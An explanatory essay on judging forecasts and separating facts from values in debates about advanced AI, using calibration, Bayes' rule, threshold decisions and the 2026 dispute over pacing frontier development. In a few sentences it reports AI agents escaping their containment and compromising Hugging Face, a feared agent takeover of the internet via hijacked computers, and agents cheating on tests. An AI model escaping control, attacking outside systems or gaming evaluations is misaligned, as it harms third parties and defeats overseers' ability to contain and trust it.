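# How to form and revise views about advanced AI

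## What makes a view about AI good or bad

Advanced AI means, roughly, computer systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or near the level of skilled people. Most adults now need an opinion about it, if only to vote or choose a course of study, and the evidence for those opinions changes within months. How to form and revise them well is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, and for empirical research on forecasting. Almost all of the method applies to other subjects too, but it is harder to apply to AI because the subject changes quickly and few of the big predictions about it can be checked yet.

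In December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with tools, sometimes thousands of them together. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, but sees no large effect so far on GDP or employment. Developers don't fully control their systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to hold them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused part of its development work.

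One view about AI that quickly went out of date was a forecast about mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Respondents estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd, who dates the survey to December 2024, gives the median answer as about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof, found by AI agents, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with an initially smooth fluid reaching unbounded speed in a finite time. By October, according to Todd's count, AI had solved hundreds of other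 important open problems.

How badly the forecast missed depends on the exact question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the questions have barely changed between survey rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 wording. Respondents were asked to imagine giving an AI a list of long-standing unsolved problems and having it solve one "without more input from humans". The task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. In 2023 the respondents gave even odds that this would be feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050. By the end of 2024 the date had, if anything, moved slightly later, but the shift may be noise because each task received around 250 answers in 2023.

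A strict reader could say that the Navier–Stokes proof fails the condition about human input. OpenAI staff moved agents from other problems when this one began to look promising, gave them a solution that other agents had found to a related problem, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the approach relied heavily on published work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Neither point gives much support to the 2054 date, because human mathematicians also build on published work, and the steering took place within a run of about 88 hours. The definition of "feasible" also favors an earlier date, since a task that a laboratory finishes in September was feasible some time before.

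### What people disagree about

People disagree about how fast AI will advance, what it can do now, how it will affect the economy, whether it could cause a catastrophe and what governments should do.

Even the present abilities of AI systems can be hard to judge, although anyone can test a system. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that the recent results are impressive but holds that the creative core of mathematics lies in discovering and understanding concepts, which is more than proving theorems. This is partly a disagreement about what to count. Researchers try to settle such matters with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare AI systems. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting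 and Scenario Analysis*, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them.

A common measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions, said 2028. Occupation also seems to matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports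 interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

The economic disputes often rest on a technical one. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed experts about 2035, 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Hardly anyone chose a position in between. CFR interprets this as a split between those who expect ever larger and costlier models to stay ahead and those who expect breakthroughs to make strong models small and cheap.

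Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more, day to day, about something else.

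The other disputes become most acute over policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. Some of the companies have also asked for a slowdown, but Axios quotes the US Treasury's reply that "we can't pause" because China won't.

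### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks an event has even odds of happening by 2054 has a credence of 50% that it will happen by then, and a smaller credence that it will happen by 2026. Stating a credence makes a vague opinion precise enough for later events to count for or against it.

A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their results, so that about 70% of the claims they hold at 70% turn out true. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. For example, Todd gave a Millennium-type result a 7% chance by December 2027, which looks terrible now. But about one in fourteen of a perfectly calibrated person's 7% claims come true, so this forecast alone doesn't show that Todd is poorly calibrated.

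The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Scores range from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 1, for complete confidence in the wrong one, so lower is better. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Todd's 7% scores 0.93², or about 0.86.

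Calibration alone is too weak a test. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. Ann says "30%" every morning. Ben says "90%" on 50 of the mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days. On the other 150 he says "10%", and it rains on 15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ann has only repeated the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, and nobody could use her forecasts to choose a day for a wedding. Ben's Brier score is better, at 0.09 compared with Ann's 0.21. Anyone who always states the base rate scores the base rate times its complement, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A calibrated forecaster improves on that by the amount by which their forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, which for Ben is a quarter of (0.9 − 0.3)² plus three quarters of (0.1 − 0.3)², or 0.12.

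A commentator who responds to every claimed breakthrough with "most such claims come to little" may be calibrated but nearly useless, because that response doesn't distinguish the claims that will hold up from those that won't. Giving extreme probabilities that distinguish them poorly is worse.

Applying any of this to AI is awkward because forecasts can be scored only once their outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that can be scored are also not independent. Someone who underestimates the general pace of progress will forecast too low on mathematics, programming and company revenue, so what looks like three errors may be one error counted three times.

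Scores come after the event. Bayes' rule tells a person how to change a credence as evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Say a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbour is away this week, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees his mailbox overflowing. That would happen 60% of the time if he were away and 5% of the time if he were at home, a likelihood ratio of 12. Her odds become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, and her credence rises to 75%. If she had started at 1%, because he almost never travels, her credence would have risen only to about 11%. So two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still hold very different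 credences. Sarma and colleagues observe something like this among AI forecasters, where people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Wrong views and unreasonable ones

Whether a view about AI was well judged depends on what its holder could have known at the time, not on how things turned out. A man who hears a reliable forecast of a 10% chance of rain and leaves his umbrella at home has made a reasonable decision, even if he gets soaked. A driver who runs a red light and gets home safely has still judged badly.

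In December 2024 the evidence on AI and research mathematics was thin and mostly discouraging. The research organisation Epoch AI had just launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems much harder than those in school competitions, and AI systems solved 2% of them. A mathematician who later joined the project recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a feeling at the launch that AI systems would stay under 5% and the benchmark would remain hard for years. The Navier–Stokes problem itself had been open for about 90 years. Given this evidence, it was defensible to forecast even odds of a solution by a date some decades away, but not to be nearly certain that there would be no solution before 2030. We can't tell from the median date alone how many of the researchers were that certain.

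Some faults in the surveys were visible before any outcome was known. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents the same about every occupation, which sounds like much the same question, and got 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may come from people reading "task" and "occupation" differently. But the answers also varied with the format of the question. Half the respondents asked about tasks were given probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Since changing the format doubled the wait, most respondents can't have had a settled view. AI Impacts itself advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates, which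 seems right.

Todd's account of his own misses separates reasonable bets that lost from mistakes in reasoning. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was reasonable, even though progress continued at the faster rate. But he also made a reasoning mistake when he read small early gains on benchmarks as small progress. On the kind of curve that the scores had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He could have caught that at the time with a simple calculation.

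A view that was reasonable when formed can also become unreasonable if its holder doesn't revise it as evidence arrives. FrontierMath scores reached 10 to 25% within months of the launch, 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That condition was easier to meet than the one in the 2054 forecast, but the date was much earlier. In May 2026, an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation", and bet that progress was not about to level off. Anyone still repeating the 2054 forecast that summer held a view that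 the evidence no longer supported.

That did not make what happened in September predictable. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success: "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" (quoted by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI began training the model that found the proof on 28 August, so for most of that month even the company's staff lacked the most informative evidence.

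A correct forecast needs as much scrutiny as a wrong one. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who in July 2025 foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but how much credit he deserves depends on his reasons and on how many of the other breakthroughs he predicted never came.

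## Separating what will happen from what would be good and what to do

Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics only concerned what would happen, so events could show whether he was right. Most opinions about AI are less simple. "AI companies should slow down" combines forecasts of what will happen if they do and if they don't with a judgement about which result is better. People who don't separate the forecasts from the judgement may argue over evidence when they disagree about values, or question each other's morals when they only disagree about what will happen.

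A descriptive question is about what was, is or will be true, including what would happen if someone took a certain step. "Will AI do most office work by 2035?" and "Would a tax on computing power delay that?" are both descriptive. A normative question is about what is good, fair or acceptable, such as whether cheaper services would make up for lost jobs. A policy question is about what to do, and answering it requires both descriptive and normative premises. For example, deciding whether governments should tax computing power requires a view of what the tax would do and which of its effects matter.

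A example simpler than AI shows how to separate the predictions in a policy dispute from the values. Two neighbours disagree about closing their town's main street to cars. Each writes down how much trade they expect the shops to lose, how many accidents the closure would prevent and where the traffic would go, then which of these effects they care about and roughly how much. They then ask whether they would still disagree if their predictions were identical. Suppose both accepted that the shops would lose 5% of their trade and that accidents would fall by half. If one of them would still oppose the closure, they differ over values, and another traffic study won't help. A study would help if accepting the same predictions ended the disagreement.

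Deciding what to do requires predicting what would happen under each option. Two people can agree on where AI is heading if nobody intervenes and still disagree about what a law would do. Someone who opposes the law because they expect it to fail may care about the danger as much as someone who supports it.

David Hume gave the classic reason why predictions alone can't settle what to do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morals start with claims about what is and move, without explanation, to claims about what ought to be, so their conclusions contain something their premises lack. When the US Treasury says that America can't pause AI because China won't, the missing premise is that falling behind China would be worse than the risks of keeping up. That premise may be true, but it needs its own defence.

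Some philosophers have tried to derive what we ought to do from facts alone. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay Smith five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics reply that this follows only if people ought to keep their promises, a normative premise that most of us supply without noticing. The critics' point is enough for practical purposes, because the premises people don't notice are the ones that cause trouble.

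### Words that mix fact and value

A system is safe if its risk is low enough, so "safe" combines an estimate of the risk with a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Two engineers can agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious accident and still disagree about whether it is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he is confident the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". The forecaster Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They probably disagree about how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. But without a number for "very small", a reader can't tell how much of the dispute is about that difficulty and how much is about the standard.

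Calling something "overhyped" similarly compares what people expected with what happened, and also implies that it has had more attention than it deserves. Todd addressed the comparison when he checked 18 months of forecasts against results. A doctor could accept all his scores and still think that malaria should get some of the money and attention that now go to AI.

Engineers use the word "progress" differently from everyone else. To an engineer, a model has made progress if it gets better at a task, even if that task is breaking into computer networks. In everyday use, progress means that life improves. "You can't stand in the way of progress" is plausible because of the first meaning and stirring because of the second. It is better to say what has changed and then say separately whether the change is welcome, as in "models got much better at hacking this year, and that worries me."

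Survey questions can also mix predictions with value judgments. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public answered that it would be somewhat or very positive. To answer, people had to predict AI's effects and weigh the good ones against the bad. The groups may differ in what they predict, in how they weigh it, or in both, and a single answer can't show which. News reports could easily overlook this and say that experts predict a better future than the public does.

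In the institute's narrower questions, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public, so some of the gap does come from different predictions. The two groups hardly differed on forming meaningful relationships, which 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected people to get worse at. But two people who both expect better problem-solving and worse relationships could still give opposite answers to the overall question if one cares more about relationships and the other about problem-solving. We can't tell from the percentages how often that happened.

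Another question in the survey, closer to pure description, used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, experts on average expected AI to reach level 8.06 by 2040, superforecasters 7.89 and the public 7.25. So the public tends to expect a smaller change as well as a less welcome one, though a person can hold either belief without the other.

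### The dispute over pacing

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training such a model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block releases and training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that an agency would also stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

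David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks applies it to rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. "Regulatory capture" is another mixed term, because it combines a prediction about who would gain with a judgment that this would be wrong.

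Amodei gives several of his factual premises in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also draws on the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas a delay in 2023 would have achieved little because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also believes that only a law can bind every company.

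Some of his values conflict. He wants AI's medical benefits soon, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that society should have a say in how people use the technology. This is why he wants to slow down but opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

A supporter could argue as follows. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground, so all of them go faster than any of them wants. Only a rule that covers everyone changes that. Lawsuits can't replace the rule, because they come after the harm and no company can pay more in damages than it owns. If there is a real chance of a disaster on that scale, a few months' delay is a small sacrifice.

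Sacks starts from different facts. He says the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that don't work for the many small, specialised models businesses use. If compliance costs $10 million a year, for example, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company with $20 million. He also holds that the leading laboratories don't need a law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer to the first essay, which is that the companies are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence. In his view, they don't need an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel", and product liability and market pressure already discipline them. He also thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic", he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers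 to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

He seems to value open competition, to distrust arrangements between large companies and the state, and to think that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must first show that the restriction is necessary. Other arguments also support his case. An agency that can forbid a training run would have great power over what may become the most important technology, and it would depend for expertise on the companies it regulates. Temporary rules tend to outlast the reasons for them, and the damage to competition would remain even if the danger turned out to be small.

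Evidence can inform several of the factual disagreements, including whether the companies can slow down by themselves. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to make later models more capable, and Parekh reports that it has put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. This gives Sacks some support. But 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone, as we would expect if fear of rivals limits how far a company will go alone. The median estimates from Lifland's model are that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months and the 14-day wait by about four weeks, while the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The ranges around these medians are very wide, so they are better for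 comparing the measures than for predicting when anything will happen.

Reading a bill can show who would have to comply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a cutoff at 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of the amount associated with the leading models. Parekh describes the framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. The argument about startups would be stronger if the final cutoff were 10²⁵ than if it were close to 10²⁷, where much of the argument would no longer apply. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so a cutoff that spares small developers may also miss some of the danger.

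Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that licensing doesn't have to lead to capture, and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This refutes the claim that capture is certain, but it doesn't show how likely capture is when a few companies understand the technology better than any regulator. Europe will partly test liability from 9 December 2026, when makers of standalone software become strictly liable for defective products, meaning that they pay damages even if they weren't careless. The test won't show cleanly what liability can do alone, because the European Union also has a separate AI law. Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault and add regulation to it, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

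Who proposed the rules is weak evidence about what they would do. Anthropic could gain from a law that also protects the public. Its interest is a good reason to check its factual claims, but doesn't show that they are false. Other critics treat these points separately. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design. Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects the safety work to take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

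To apply the test, suppose Amodei and Sacks both came to believe that the law would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% and leave three large AI companies instead of ten. They might still disagree about how much competition is worth giving up for one percentage point of safety. If they both came to believe that the law wouldn't affect competition, the charge of regulatory capture would no longer apply, and Sacks would have to oppose the law on other grounds or accept it. Lifland and Amodei, by contrast, both want to avoid a catastrophe and both worry about China, so most of their dispute might disappear if they agreed on how long the safety work would take.

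### How likely is likely enough

People often assume that they have to agree on the size of a risk before they can agree on what to do about it. A simple rule from decision theory shows when that is true. Suppose that a frost would kill seedlings worth $200, and that covering them takes $10 worth of work. Covering them pays if the chance of frost times $200 is more than $10, which means a chance above 5%. In general, act when

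probability × loss > cost

so the threshold for acting is cost ÷ loss. A gardener who puts the chance of frost at 10% and one who puts it at 90% should both cover their plants, although they disagree wildly about the weather. A third who says 2% should leave them uncovered.

The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If it removes only part of the risk, the threshold is higher:

threshold = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

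In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. By the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. This example compares one person at 0.1% with another at 20%. It assumes that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and that advanced AI, once it arrived, would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about one in six of all deaths. Under these assumptions, people would also die because of delay, a or point Amodei raises with his father's illness. The table's figures for three measures are invented, though the four-month delay lies within Lifland's estimate for the longer waiting period.

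| Measure | Deaths caused by the delay | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Person at 0.1% | Person at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing that adds a week | 190,000 | 5% | 0.05% | backs it | backs it |
| Waiting period that adds four months | 3.3 million | 10% | 0.4% | opposes it | backs it |
| Ten-year halt that many developers evade | 100 million | 5% | 25% | opposes it | opposes it |

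For the person at 0.1%, the testing saves 400,000 lives on average (8 billion × 0.1% × 5%) and loses 190,000. Both people can therefore support the testing, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200. They disagree about the waiting period, which the sceptic expects to save 800,000 lives and lose 3.3 million. Even the person at 20% should oppose the leaky halt, which saves an expected 80 million lives and loses 100 million. One of the institute's sceptics remarked that a 1% and a 25% chance call for the same response, which is correct for any measure whose threshold is below 1%.

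The calculation also depends on values. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations may put the loss a hundred times higher, which lowers the threshold for supporting the waiting period from 0.4% to 0.004%. Two people who both put the risk at 0.1% can therefore disagree about the measure because they value the loss differently, and evidence about AI won't settle that difference. Anyone who shares Sacks's worry about concentrated power should also count it against the measure. The share of the risk removed matters just as much as the risk itself. If the waiting period removed only a thousandth of the danger, the threshold would be about 42% for the first person and 0.4% for the one who counts future generations, so both should oppose it. People arguing publicly about AI focus on the chance of doom and say surprisingly little about how much of that risk a measure would remove.

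The rule has known weaknesses. Even a ridiculous story passes the threshold if the imagined loss is large enough, so a person needs some reason to take a danger seriously before multiplying its probability by billions of deaths. A measure can also create new dangers, such as giving a hostile state the lead, and the calculation has to include them. Many people also think it matters who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it, which a total of expected deaths leaves out. They can still use the calculation for what it covers and then say what else they are weighing.

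### When hopes and fears shape predictions

People who know the difference between a prediction and a preference still let one influence the other. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the idea that we judge both a technology's risks and its benefits by a general feeling that it is good or bad. If this is right, something we like will seem both useful and harmless, even though powerful technologies often carry both large benefits and large risks.

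In one experiment, participants rated the risks and benefits of a range of technologies and activities. High risk ratings tended to go with low benefit ratings, and this link was stronger among participants who were put under time pressure. In a second experiment, participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about them, and rated them again. Each text made one of four claims: that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. Texts about benefits tended to change the risk ratings too, and texts about risks tended to change the benefit ratings. For example, people who read that a technology was very useful came to think it less dangerous.

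Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2022 with two larger samples. They estimated the original correlation between judgements of risk and benefit at −0.74 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), with a wide margin of error from −0.92 to −0.30. Their own data showed the inverse relationship again, except that reading about low benefits did not change how risky people thought a technology was. Some of the effect could also be reasonable inference, since people might suppose that society tolerates a very useful technology partly because it is fairly safe. But that inference alone would not explain why hurrying people strengthens the link.

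Someone whose predictions about AI are all good or all bad has reason to be suspicious of them. A person who expects AI to destroy jobs, make no real discoveries, lose its investors' money and possibly kill everyone may be right on every count, but these are separate questions, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. An enthusiast who expects cures and growth and dismisses every risk has the same problem. By using the word "panic", Sacks suggests that fear is driving other people's estimates. It probably is in some cases, but we need evidence about AI to tell whether the estimates are too high.

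Caution can also distort a credence. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 2% chance may say 20% "to be on the safe side". But the threshold rule already accounts for how bad the disaster would be, so raising the probability counts the harm twice. It also worsens the person's forecasts on every other question that depends on that credence. The other common distortion is to say "society would never allow it", which treats a judgement that something is unacceptable as a forecast that it won't happen.

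Predicting something can also lead people to approve of it, usually when they call it "inevitable". Once people believe advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, objecting to it starts to seem childish, and they soon speak as if it were acceptable. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of George W. Bush's and Al Gore's chances, while all other facts about the candidates stayed the same. Both Republicans and Democrats rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when it looked more likely.

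Whether an outcome is inevitable matters to policy only because it affects what a measure would achieve. Trying to prevent the inevitable is pointless, but delaying it may not be, which is why we pay doctors to postpone death. A prediction that some AI outcome is inevitable is also worth questioning, since what happens with AI depends partly on laws, investment and public pressure. Karpf, who insists that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable. The prediction can usually be made more precise, for example "Some company will build this by 2030 unless governments stop it", which leaves open whether governments should stop it.

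### Whether facts and values can be fully separated

Some philosophers of science deny that anyone can keep values out of the descriptive part. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much they need before accepting or rejecting it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. A tester who declares that an AI model can't help anyone build a biological weapon has likewise judged that the evidence is strong enough to stop testing,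 given how bad a mistake would be.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. A batch of vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children, so no single level of evidence is right for accepting that it is pure, but the same probability can inform both decisions. The threshold rule relies on this division of labour, since a forecaster supplies the probability and everyone else supplies their own costs and losses. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a further claim about it.

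Heather Douglas gave the objection a more practical form in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Researchers have to make choices about doubtful cases before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas studied research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer will raise more false alarms, while counting them as healthy will miss more real dangers. The choice affects the final number, and a reader who sees only that number can't undo its effect.

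Tests of AI systems involve many such choices. An evaluator reading the record of an agent's work may be unsure whether the agent cheated or misunderstood the task, and the reported rate of cheating depends on how the evaluator counts the doubtful cases. Values also affect which questions people ask. For its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a collapse as existential only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity but allowed a recovery would not have counted. The definition is clear and useful for forecasting, but someone had to decide which disasters were worth asking about.

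Douglas is right that Jeffrey's reply doesn't remove values from research, because a probability can only be as neutral as the data behind it. But her objection doesn't undermine most of the practice. She accepts letting values influence how much evidence to demand, but rejects treating the wish that something were true as a reason to believe it. People who aren't researchers can follow that distinction too. Researchers can also report the result under both a strict and a lenient way of counting, which is close to Gregor Betz's 2013 proposal that scientists hedge their claims until the disputed choices no longer matter.

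The choice between strict and lenient counting matters in practice when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a measure's threshold. Suppose strict counting gives a risk of 0.5% and lenient counting gives 2%. Both are above the 0.05% threshold for the outside testing in the table, so the choice of method doesn't affect that decision. It does affect the decision on a measure with a 1% threshold, so there it is worth finding out how the evaluators treated the doubtful cases and why.

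## Stating a view precisely and making a first estimate

Forecasters have the same trouble with doubtful cases as people who test AI systems. Two people could bet on the forecast "AI will be able to do a week's work by the end of next year" and still argue over who had won, because they might disagree about what kind of work counts, how often the AI has to succeed and how much help it may have. To settle this in advance, forecasters write resolution criteria, which define what will count as the forecast having come true, by when, and who decides.

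The best time to write them is before anyone knows who will gain from a strict reading. If a builder promises a couple a new kitchen "by Easter", the three of them can easily agree in January that a kitchen without cupboard doors isn't finished, but agreeing will be much harder on Easter Monday, when the final payment is due.

### Writing resolution criteria

A usable forecast about AI might read: "On 31 December 2026, METR's time-horizon page will list at least one model with an 80% time horizon of five hours or more." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how such figures are calculated. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.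 The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The forecast still has gaps. METR doesn't measure every model, so its page may not include the best system in existence. METR also revises its figures. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks, which raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 138 minutes to 214. A bet that this horizon was above three hours would have lost before the revision but won after it. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Adding one sentence to the forecast would close these gaps: "The figure on the page that day counts, whichever task set METR is using, and if there is no page the bet is off."

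Precise criteria can still miss what people care about. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated on METR's scale with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The title goes too far, since a chart can be accurate for the benchmark tasks it covers, but a forecast of METR's published horizons is a poor substitute for a forecast of how well AI will do office work.

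### How the definition of AGI changes the date

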